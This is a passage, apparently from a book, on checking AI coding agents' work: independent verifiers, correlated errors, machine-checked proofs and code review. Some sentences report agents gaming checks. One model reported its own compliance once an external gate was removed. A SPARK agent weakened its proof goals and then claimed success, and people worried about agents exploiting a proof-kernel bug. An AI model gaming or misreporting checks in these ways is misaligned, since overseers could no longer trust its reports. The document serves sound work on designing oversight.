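When the shop's builder finishes the payment code, its conversation contains a plan, an interpretation of the specification and a reason for every choice. If it reviews the code in the same conversation, it starts from all of these. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a reviewer that starts from the acceptance criteria and the work itself, and is told that it didn't write the code and must test each claim. A team can also use a different model for the review, since the same model has the same training even in a fresh conversation.

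The builder also shouldn't control when the verifier runs. If each run of a check has an independent 20% chance of passing a bad change, a builder that can run it five times and report the best result will get the change through 67% of the time. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a development method in which a program outside the model controls each gate, so the agent can ask to move on but can't approve its own request. When one version of the tool lost this external control, the model began reporting its own compliance, and that version was withdrawn. Moreira calls this a single uncontrolled observation.

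Finally, the verifier shouldn't benefit when the builder succeeds. An agent told to get the change released has the same reason as the builder to overlook a fault. Sion and April also forbid the verifier to repair anything, because it would then be judging its own code. But an agent rewarded for each fault it reports may report faults that don't exist. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) had verifiers examine programs that agents had moved to a new language or framework. To guard against false reports, they counted a fault only if the verifier supplied a test that passed on the original program, failed on the new one, and gave the same result three times.

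### From the specification to a counterexample

Sion and April's procedure has five steps.

1. The verifier reads the specification, the Verification Contract and the program's public interface, but not the code behind it. It writes tests for each guarantee and lists any questions the specification leaves open.
2. The system freezes these tests, so that neither agent can change them.
3. The verifier reads the code, without permission to edit it. It looks for limits and error handling that the specification doesn't mention, plants faults, and adds tests for those that the existing tests miss.
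4. The system runs all the tests. For each failure, the builder receives a counterexample, but not the test itself or a suggested fix.
5. The builder repairs the code or disputes the counterexample by pointing to the specification. The system then repeats the tests. After a fixed number of rounds, any guarantee that still fails goes into the report for a person to consider.

The order in which a verifier reads the specification and the code matters because reading the code can influence what it tests. Suppose the shop's specification says that a purchase key belongs to a customer, but the builder ties it to a login session. A verifier that reads the code first sees careful handling of sessions and may write every test within one session. A verifier that reads the specification first has more reason to try logging out. It might report that Ann paid with key A, logged out and in again, and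 retried with key A, and that the shop recorded two transactions instead of the one allowed.

A counterexample gives the agent less information than the test itself, but far more than a bare rejection. Cuadron and Gupta found that one round of telling two of their models which tests had failed achieved as much as about three rounds of telling them only that verification had failed. After eight rounds of bare rejections, more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

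### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose the builder's tests and a separate verifier each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if 15% of faults are of a kind neither can detect, at least that many get through, and the verifier catches at most a quarter of the faults the tests missed, instead of four-fifths.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then:

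share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 20%, the share of faults that both checks miss is 4% + 16% × ρ. A correlation of about 0.69 gives the 15% in the example. This share can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates, so adding a second check never lets more faults through, but it may catch almost no new ones.

The worry that separate workers make the same mistakes goes back to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and taking the majority answer, assuming the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all the versions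 on a million random inputs.

Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities shared failures, as did versions from the same university. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle between such points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They didn't think any of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which later authors have partly blamed.

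Extra versions still helped when Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting a rare bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. In each of those 419 cases, at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same input.

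Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions in IEEE 1012 and still use the same model. He therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and verifier, by dividing the share of the builder's faults that the verifier misses by the share of faults from elsewhere that it misses. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the shop's verifier misses 30% of the builder's faults and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. A high ratio could also mean that the builder's faults are subtler than those planted from elsewhere, so the two sets should be about equally hard to detect.

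Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. The shop could ask two models whether a retry can create a second transaction and, separately, whether a retry can never do so. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake on one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method can't detect an error when both models give wrong answers that don't contradict each other across the two questions.

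### An experiment with a separate verifier

Sion and April tested their procedure on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two. The services had 46 planted faults in total. Each fault was a small change to a correct program, and the changed program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests, and then separate verifiers wrote theirs. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses and their method before the experiment.

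| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | The same, after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Separate verifier, specification only | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Separate verifier, specification and code together | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Separate verifier, specification first and then code | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| The same two stages with GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

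Except in the last row, the separate verifier was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a fresh conversation. With both stages, it found more faults than the builder's tests did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But the difference comes from only 12 of the 46 faults. The separate verifier did better on 11 of them and the builder did better on one. On the equipment service, the two found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

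The results differed mostly on faults in details that the builder had programmed correctly but hadn't tested. In the payment service, the builder tied purchase keys to the customer, as the specification required, but none of its tests would have failed if somebody had later tied them to the session instead. The builder's tests never caught that fault or a similar one involving long lists, while the two-stage verifier caught them in six of ten attempts.

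Reading the specification before the code also revealed questions the specification left open. In all five runs on the payment service, the two-stage verifier asked whether an empty purchase key was valid. Neither the builder nor the verifier that received the specification and code together ever asked. Code always does something with an empty key, so seeing the code may make the question look settled.

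As far as the visible and hidden tests could show, all 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the separate verifier had no real mistakes to catch. It did write better protection against future mistakes, which is useful for code that agents will keep changing. But measuring how many bad programs it would stop would require larger tasks or vaguer specifications, where builders do fail.

### Does the verifier need to be a different model?

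GPT-5.5, from another company, found no more faults than the builder's own tests. The verifier that used the builder's model did better than GPT-5.5 on thirteen faults and worse on none. This is evidence that a different company's model doesn't always do better, but it doesn't settle whether using different models helps.

With only one pair of models, nobody can separate the effect of switching to another company's model from the effect of changing skill or effort. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run, compared with 126,000 for the other verifier. More importantly, a different model should help most when the builder misreads the specification and a copy of the same model would misread it in the same way, but this builder never misread the specification. The experiment also replaced the other verifier with GPT-5.5, so it didn't measure what the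 two would find together.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. The records of the Claude Opus 4.6 reviews are also incomplete, and the figures come from one of the better combinations of runs.

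Hong and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the verifier's skill matters. They gave six verifiers an hour each with 88 rewritten programs that had already passed thousands of fixed tests. The two that used Claude Opus 5, with different instructions and settings, found a fault in 55.7% and 53.4% of the programs. The four that used weaker models found one in 22% to 26%. But the weaker verifiers still helped, because in four of the 60 programs where any verifier found a fault, the only one to find it used a weaker model.

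The formula helps explain why skill can matter more than diversity. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge simple claims and read their verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. If two checks each miss 20% of faults, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share of faults that both miss from about 10% to 8%. Replacing one of them with a check that misses 10% would reduce it to about 6%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

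Verifiers that make different mistakes from the agent may also become harder to find as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The shop should therefore choose the best verifier it can afford and consider a second one from another company for work where a missed fault would be expensive.

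### Asking for a failing test

A separate agent is much less useful if it only gives an opinion. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge whether each of 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, was correct. The models were right 53% of the time. Lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, and strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Under the shop's earlier assumptions, with 4% of changes bad and $5,000 at stake, a reviewer that catches a tenth of the bad changes saves about $20 per change. That is less than the $30 the check costs, even with no false alarms.

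The verifiers in Hong and colleagues' experiment did much better, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. They could compare against the original program, which gave them a reliable source of correct answers that Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers lacked. A finding also counted only if they could demonstrate it. Some of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers wrote tests that didn't help because they were based on a wrong idea of the right answer. The shop can help its verifier by giving it the old payment code, worked examples from the contract, or records of past orders with known outcomes.

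### When the verifier blocks correct work

The two-stage verifier in Sion and April's experiment found the most planted faults, but the gate based on its tests initially blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The harness that ran the tests caused most of this blocking. Programmers often write one test that takes a list of inputs, and the harness called such tests without any inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference program. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid.

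With the harness corrected, the gate still blocked eight programs. Only about 0.7% of the verifier's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. If each test has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all 100-test sets will contain at least one wrong test.

When Sion and April counted only tests that passed on the reference program, the gate blocked two programs. Both times, a test required the service to accept passwords containing characters that can't be encoded. The specification didn't cover such passwords, but the reference program happened to accept them. The shop has no reference program for a new feature, so it couldn't filter out bad tests this way. It would probably see closer to eight programs blocked than two. The GPT-5.5 verifier blocked none after the correction, so it could be the better choice where delays do more harm than faults.

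No program became incorrect because of a bad counterexample. In one run, the builder worked out that the harness had omitted the inputs and left its program unchanged. Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of false alarms by rejecting correct work at random. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the completion rate by at most two points, but rejecting half removed most of the benefit of checking. Builders therefore need a way to dispute a counterexample, and a person should see the dispute because a builder can also wrongly blame the test.

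### The healthcare platform's checks

Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed how the healthcare platform operator's checks worked from two interviews with her and the project's records. Her building agent began each session by reading a rulebook of lessons from earlier failures. Besides the agent that reviewed each change, other new agents sometimes audited larger parts of the platform. For difficult decisions, she also sent the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which answered without seeing one another's replies.

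When the agents wrote a test for a past failure, they recreated the failure to confirm that the test caught it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The platform's checks addressed 69 of 84 concerns from published security guidance, though nobody had consulted that guidance when creating the checks. This count measures what the checks were meant to cover and is little evidence of how well they worked.

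Several separate checkers failed in ways that separating them from the builder couldn't have prevented. The backup monitors checked whether the backup process had finished, but a process can complete every step and still save an empty file. The audit had stopped running, and the absence of alerts looked the same as a clean result. The monitor whose mistaken repairs disrupted the platform had too much power to act on its own conclusions.

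### Questions to ask of any checker

Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these failures: whether a check observes the intended outcome, whether it ran, whether missing results stay visible, and how much harm a wrong result can do. The experiments with separate verifiers suggest three more.

| Question | How the shop could find out |
|---|---|
| Does it observe the outcome that matters? | Restore last night's backup on a spare machine and count the orders |
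| Did it run? | Have each run leave a dated record, and treat a missing record as a failure |
| Do missing results count? | Compare the results with a fixed list of expected checks |
| Can it tell good work from bad? | Run it on a program known to be correct and on copies with planted faults |
| Does it miss what the builder misses? | Compare its miss rate on the builder's past mistakes with its miss rate on other faults |
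| Can the builder influence it? | List who can start it, stop it, edit its tests or change its instructions |
| What can it do when it is wrong? | Trigger a false alarm in staging and see what happens |

A short program can run these checks on the checker, such as comparing two lists or raising an alarm when a record is missing. They don't need another AI agent, which would need a checker of its own. Running the tests on a correct program would have exposed Sion and April's harness problem before the experiment began. Sion and April also recommend that a harness reject a test it can't run instead of reporting that the program failed. The shop's gate should therefore show whether the program passed, the program failed, or the check didn't work. If the check didn't work, the gate should still hold the change, but send the problem to whoever maintains the check.

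A monitor that can repair the live system needs tighter limits than one that only reports. The shop could let the monitor restart a stuck payment job once, but require a person to approve a second restart. Then, if the monitor mistakes a slow job for a broken one, it interrupts only one run instead of restarting the job all night.

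## Accepting code on a machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, written in enough detail for another program, the checker, to confirm each step. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a test suite or a separate verifier tries only particular inputs and can miss a fault on the rest. As in proof-carrying code, the builder can write the proof as well as the program, because the checker rejects a false step whoever wrote it.

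### A proof of a six-line function

Suppose the online shop needs a function that adds up n prices in cents. The first price is prices[0], the second is prices[1], and so on.

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

The specification has two parts. The precondition, which must be true when the function starts, is that no price is negative and the full sum is at most 2,147,483,647 cents (about $21 million), the largest number that fits in a common type of integer. The postcondition, which must be true when the function finishes, is that it returns the sum of all n prices.

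The possible lists are far too many to check one at a time, so the proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. In this function, the invariant is that i lies between 0 and n and that total is the sum of the first i prices. With prices of 40, 15 and 25, total is 0 when i is 0, then 40, 55 and 80 as i goes from 1 to 3.

The checker has to confirm five things, known as proof obligations:

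1. The invariant is true at the start. Both i and total are 0, and the sum of no prices is 0.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. If total is the sum of the first i prices, adding the next price gives the sum of the first i + 1, and i then goes up by one.
3. It gives the right answer at the end. The loop stops when i equals n, so total is then the sum of all n prices.
4. The loop does stop, because i goes up by one on each pass and must reach n.
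5. Nothing goes wrong along the way. The code reads a price only when i is less than n, so it never reads past the end of the list. No partial sum is too large, because without negative prices a partial sum can't exceed the full one.

The precondition matters for the last of these. If the list could contain refunds as negative prices, two prices of $20 million followed by a refund of $20 million would have a sum that fits, but the running total after the second price would not.

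A program is functionally correct if its result satisfies its postcondition. A weaker property is the absence of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list or producing a number that is too large. If the agent writes i = 1 instead of i = 0 on the second line, the function leaves out the first price. It still has no run-time errors, but nobody can prove it functionally correct, because total starts at 0 when it should already include the first price.

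Even a complete proof can't show whether the shop wanted the total to include shipping. That is the requirement gap again.

### Solvers and proof kernels

The obligations in this example are simple enough for a solver, a program that automatically searches for a proof of a logical statement. Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (for Ada programs) all use solvers. The builder writes the code, the preconditions and postconditions, and the loop invariants. The tool works out the obligations and passes them to the solver, which either proves each one or leaves it unproved.

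In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (the new name for Coq), the builder writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This usually takes more work, but the kernel can confirm arguments that no solver would find. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the main obstacle as getting the syntax right in Dafny and Verus, and as searching for the proof in Lean.

Solvers can also be fragile. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used solver Z3, found that minor edits to a program could break a proof about the whole program. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof with proofs that people write. The fragility matters for agents because they edit code constantly. When a solver fails to prove something, it also gives an agent little idea of what to try next, whereas Lean can show what remains to be proved after each step.

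### Security software that agents wrote and proved

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents working this way. At the German company secunet, Philipp had agents write security software in SPARK, using first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8. The agent wrote tests, contracts (the preconditions and postconditions), code and invariants, ran SPARK's prover, and fixed whatever failed. Philipp chose among the agent's suggestions and reviewed its work, but wrote none of the code, contracts or proof steps.

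The collection has about 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all of which the prover confirmed. What the proofs establish varies a lot from part to part.

| Software | Lines | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Functional correctness for SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange. Only the absence of run-time errors for the post-quantum schemes, which should resist quantum computers |
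| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Functional correctness for reading certificates and web requests. Only the absence of run-time errors for the code that handles signatures |
| TLS 1.3 and a messaging client | 15,000 | 3,496 | Absence of run-time errors |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | Absence of run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote logins | 3,800 | 1,190 | Absence of run-time errors |
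| Hash map, a store for looking up values | 1,800 | 5,039 | Functional correctness |

A person wrote the hash map and its contracts, so about a tenth of the obligations don't concern agent-written code. The other functional proofs use contracts that compare the code with a ghost model, a simple mathematical description that exists only for the proof. Philipp used ghost models where the mathematics was simple enough. None of the communication protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or that it is secure.

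Two proof obligations, including one about rearranging an 8-by-8 grid of bits in AES, were too hard for the solvers, so the agent wrote proofs of both in Isabelle.

Philipp estimates that this approach needs 20 to 40 times less human supervision than proving similar software by hand. The estimate comes from a single module, the post-quantum scheme FrodoKEM. A junior SPARK developer took about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, a ratio of 40. Counting the time spent on review and on building up the agent's instructions reduces the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It also doesn't measure the effort of proving functional correctness, since neither version of FrodoKEM had such a proof. Still, even a quarter of that saving would make proofs practical for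 many projects that can't consider them now.

### Faults that the proofs could not reveal

The FrodoKEM code contained a serious mistake even though the prover had confirmed every obligation. One step packs a message into a list of numbers, and the agent always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Known-answer tests, which compare the program's output with published results, caught the mistake only when Philipp's checks included the larger versions.

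In the SSH code, the agent swapped two fields. The standard says to derive each encryption key by joining four values in a fixed order and hashing them:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)

The agent's code put X before H in the key-derivation formula. The opening exchange between the two computers still succeeded, because it doesn't use these keys. The first encrypted message exchanged with OpenSSH, an established product, then failed. Testing against another copy of the agent's program would probably have missed the fault, since both copies would have derived the same wrong keys. A proof could have caught it only if somebody had written the formula correctly in the contract, and an agent that misreads the standard may make the same mistake there. Philipp suggests that standards bodies should publish specifications that a prover can read.

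Functional proofs do not cover timing leaks. If a program compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right. An attacker can measure this and guess the password piece by piece, even though the program always gives the right answer. Philipp ran two tools that look for such leaks, TIMECOP and dudect, and required the agent's work to pass both. He reports results for AES, X25519, Ed25519 signatures and two of the post-quantum schemes. He does not describe any particular leak that the tools caught, and they can detect only leaks that appear while they are running the code.

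The agent also sometimes weakened the question instead of fixing the code, and then reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions, but the behaviour came back in another form. He couldn't simply use a program to forbid it, because the features involved also have legitimate uses.

With the proofs complete, the trusted base still contains a good deal:

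- the specifications, which the agent wrote and a person compared with the published standards;
- the prover, the solvers and the other development tools;
- the code outside the proofs, which fetches random numbers from the operating system and handles network connections;
- the compiler, which has no correctness proof like CompCert's;
- the timing tools and the published test results;
- the tests that the agent generated, which nobody audited separately.

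### How often agents can write the proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The best single model succeeded on 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The higher figures in the paper's summary, 82%, 44% and 27%, count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

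It is easier to add the hints a solver needs to prove existing code correct. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in tests by Bursuc and colleagues. The agent in *AxDafny* (2026), which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 92.7%.

Progress on a harder set was much faster. *VeriContest* (2026), published in May, consists of about 1,000 programming-competition problems in Rust. The best model, GPT-5.5, proved code correct on 13.8% of them when given the specification and the code. It successfully wrote the specification, code and proof on 6.8%. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for every problem, reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). They translated the specifications and code into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4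 minutes and cost $1.20.

One problem is to write a function that reverses the digits of a number. The code moves digits one at a time from one variable to another, so 123 and 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. Opus 5.5 needed an invariant for this loop and found one without seeing the benchmark's own proof. The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair of numbers always gives the answer expected at the start. The proof added about 150 lines of Lean.

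The rise from 13.8% to 100% is partly due to different test conditions. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times. But newer models clearly account for much of the gain. In a smaller trial with the same tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it tried, while Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

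Serbanuta and colleagues also kept the agent from changing what it had to prove. The theorem and the translated code had to match the originals byte for byte, and Lean had to report no assumptions beyond its three standard axioms. The translation of the specifications was harder to protect, because a specification that required too little would have made the proofs easier. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. For 178 of the others, the team reviewed only a sample of 40 and found none that were wrong or too weak.

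A proof costs $1.20, far less than the $15 to $25 Anthropic gives for an automated review of a pull request. However, that price is for competition problems, which are short and precisely specified, and the shop's tickets are neither.

Agents do less well on whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 tasks built from real software projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. In a simple banking example, one specification requires that creating an account that doesn't already exist gives it a balance of zero. The agent had to write all the code and prove every specification, because the code could still contain any fault that an unproved specification would have ruled out. In August 2026, the best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects.

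Agents failed mostly on properties that depend on several parts of a project. They tended to prove each specification separately instead of first proving shared results. Being free to choose the code helped on easier projects, where agents could write a simpler program that was easier to prove correct. On harder projects, changing the code often broke proofs elsewhere.

The specifications in these benchmarks contain mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks on which the original researchers had recorded only one complete success. It found arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent completed up to 96.2% of the tasks without such errors. Faulty specifications therefore caused much of what had looked like a limit of the models.

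A wrong specification can also make results look better than they are. Of the successes that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that translated the original task poorly. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) therefore counts a program as a success only if it has a proof and matches the original ordinary-language request. By this measure, its system succeeded on 44.5% to 80% of tasks, depending on the dataset. Counting every program with a proof would have given higher figures.

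### Accepting mathematics on a proof

Mathematics is the clearest case of accepting an AI's work once it passes a checker, because a theorem doesn't depend on how a bank or a customer behaves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

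About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. But for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem, so a successful check doesn't establish that theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed it did.

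Formal statements can also be subtly wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a natural-looking Lean version that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. This mistake would be noticed quickly, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker then accepts a proof of the wrong statement.

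The definitions a theorem relies on can take much longer to read than its statement. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library. In November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them thoroughly.

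The Riemann hypothesis had a much better starting point. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
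2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it. They read an exported copy that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

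Only the first of these needed mathematical judgment. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which is one line of Lean. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. For the same reason, Sion and April want people to approve a Verification Contract before the builder starts.

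Programs checked the rest. One checker took 28 minutes to read the whole proof on a large machine, and another took just over three minutes. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines before accepting the result, although mathematicians still want to understand the ideas in them.

The communities used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do so unless somebody asked it to.

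Breitner responded by creating con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. An older version couldn't process one construction in Alpöge's proof, and it reported this as a different result from a rejection. The shop's gate should make the same distinction.

### Proofs about actions in the world

Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), want to extend this kind of assurance from programs to what AI systems do in the world. They argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other critical systems. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

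The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI's actions will have only acceptable effects, or that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some limit.

For the shop's refund script, the safety specification could be that no customer gets back more than they paid. The world model would have to cover the shop's records, the bank's handling of each payment, and anyone else who can issue refunds. If it leaves out the colleague who sometimes issues refunds by hand, a customer can still receive the money twice even though the proof is valid.

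Critics object that no adequate model of the world exists for most of what people would want an AI to do. This is a much larger version of the model gap between assumptions and live conditions. The objection is weaker for an agent that only issues refunds than for one that negotiates with suppliers by email, since nobody can write down how the suppliers will respond.

Defenders of the approach reply that a model can allow for every event that might matter without predicting which will happen. The shop's model could include the possibility that a colleague refunds any order at any moment. The script would then need to lock each order and check the balance immediately before paying to have a valid proof, and these steps would make it a better script. This works as long as the model doesn't allow too much. If it also let the bank repeat any payment at random, no refund script could be proved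 safe, and the verifier would block every refund. Someone still has to decide which events to include, and the proof can't reveal an event that everybody forgot.

The reply is convincing for narrow tasks where the outside world can interfere in only a few ways. It doesn't yet answer the objection for agents with broad freedom to act, because nobody has shown how to write a model that is wide enough to be true without being too wide to permit useful work.

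Agents have since extended proofs further into computer systems, where engineers can describe the surroundings much more exactly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify the core of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on the RISC-V processor design. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, most of them proofs. The agents also write specifications for individual functions, but people don't have to trust each one, because Rocq rejects the proof of the main theorem about the whole system if two of them conflict.

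That project's world model describes a processor, which engineers built to follow written rules. The shop's only description of the bank is a payment service's documentation. A proof about refunds would have to assume that documentation is accurate, and the shop would need to keep comparing the bank's records with its own to check this.

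## Reviewing code when agents write most of it

A change can pass its tests, satisfy a separate verifier and come with a proof without anyone having read it, but most teams still ask someone to read it. In code review, a programmer other than the author reads the pull request, comments on specific lines, and approves the change or asks for revisions. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a lighter successor to formal inspections, which were meetings where programmers with assigned roles went through code together.

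### What human review is for

People can use code review to find defects, judge design, spread knowledge and assign responsibility. Suppose a programmer at the online shop reviews the agent's first fix for double charges. She may find the defect by thinking of repeat purchases. She may also notice that the rule is somewhere the next person to change the checkout will overlook it. Reading the change teaches her how payments work, so she can help if they break while her colleague is on holiday. Her approval also records that she is responsible for the decision to release the fix.

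Reviewers find fewer defects than people expect, although teams often justify review by the defects it finds. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) notes that human reviewers rarely comment on functional defects, where the program does the wrong thing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite research in which most of the issues reviewers raised concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code. They also cite evidence that software has fewer defects after release when more people take part in reviewing it, although careful teams may simply tend to have both wider participation and fewer defects. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected many changes that had passed the tests, partly because the changes did not follow a project's conventions.

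### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the results using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

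The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the method attributes a rise of about 36% to AI (1.5 / 1.1). Comparing users directly with non-users would have been misleading because the early adopters were already much more productive.

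The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was also due to AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

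Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
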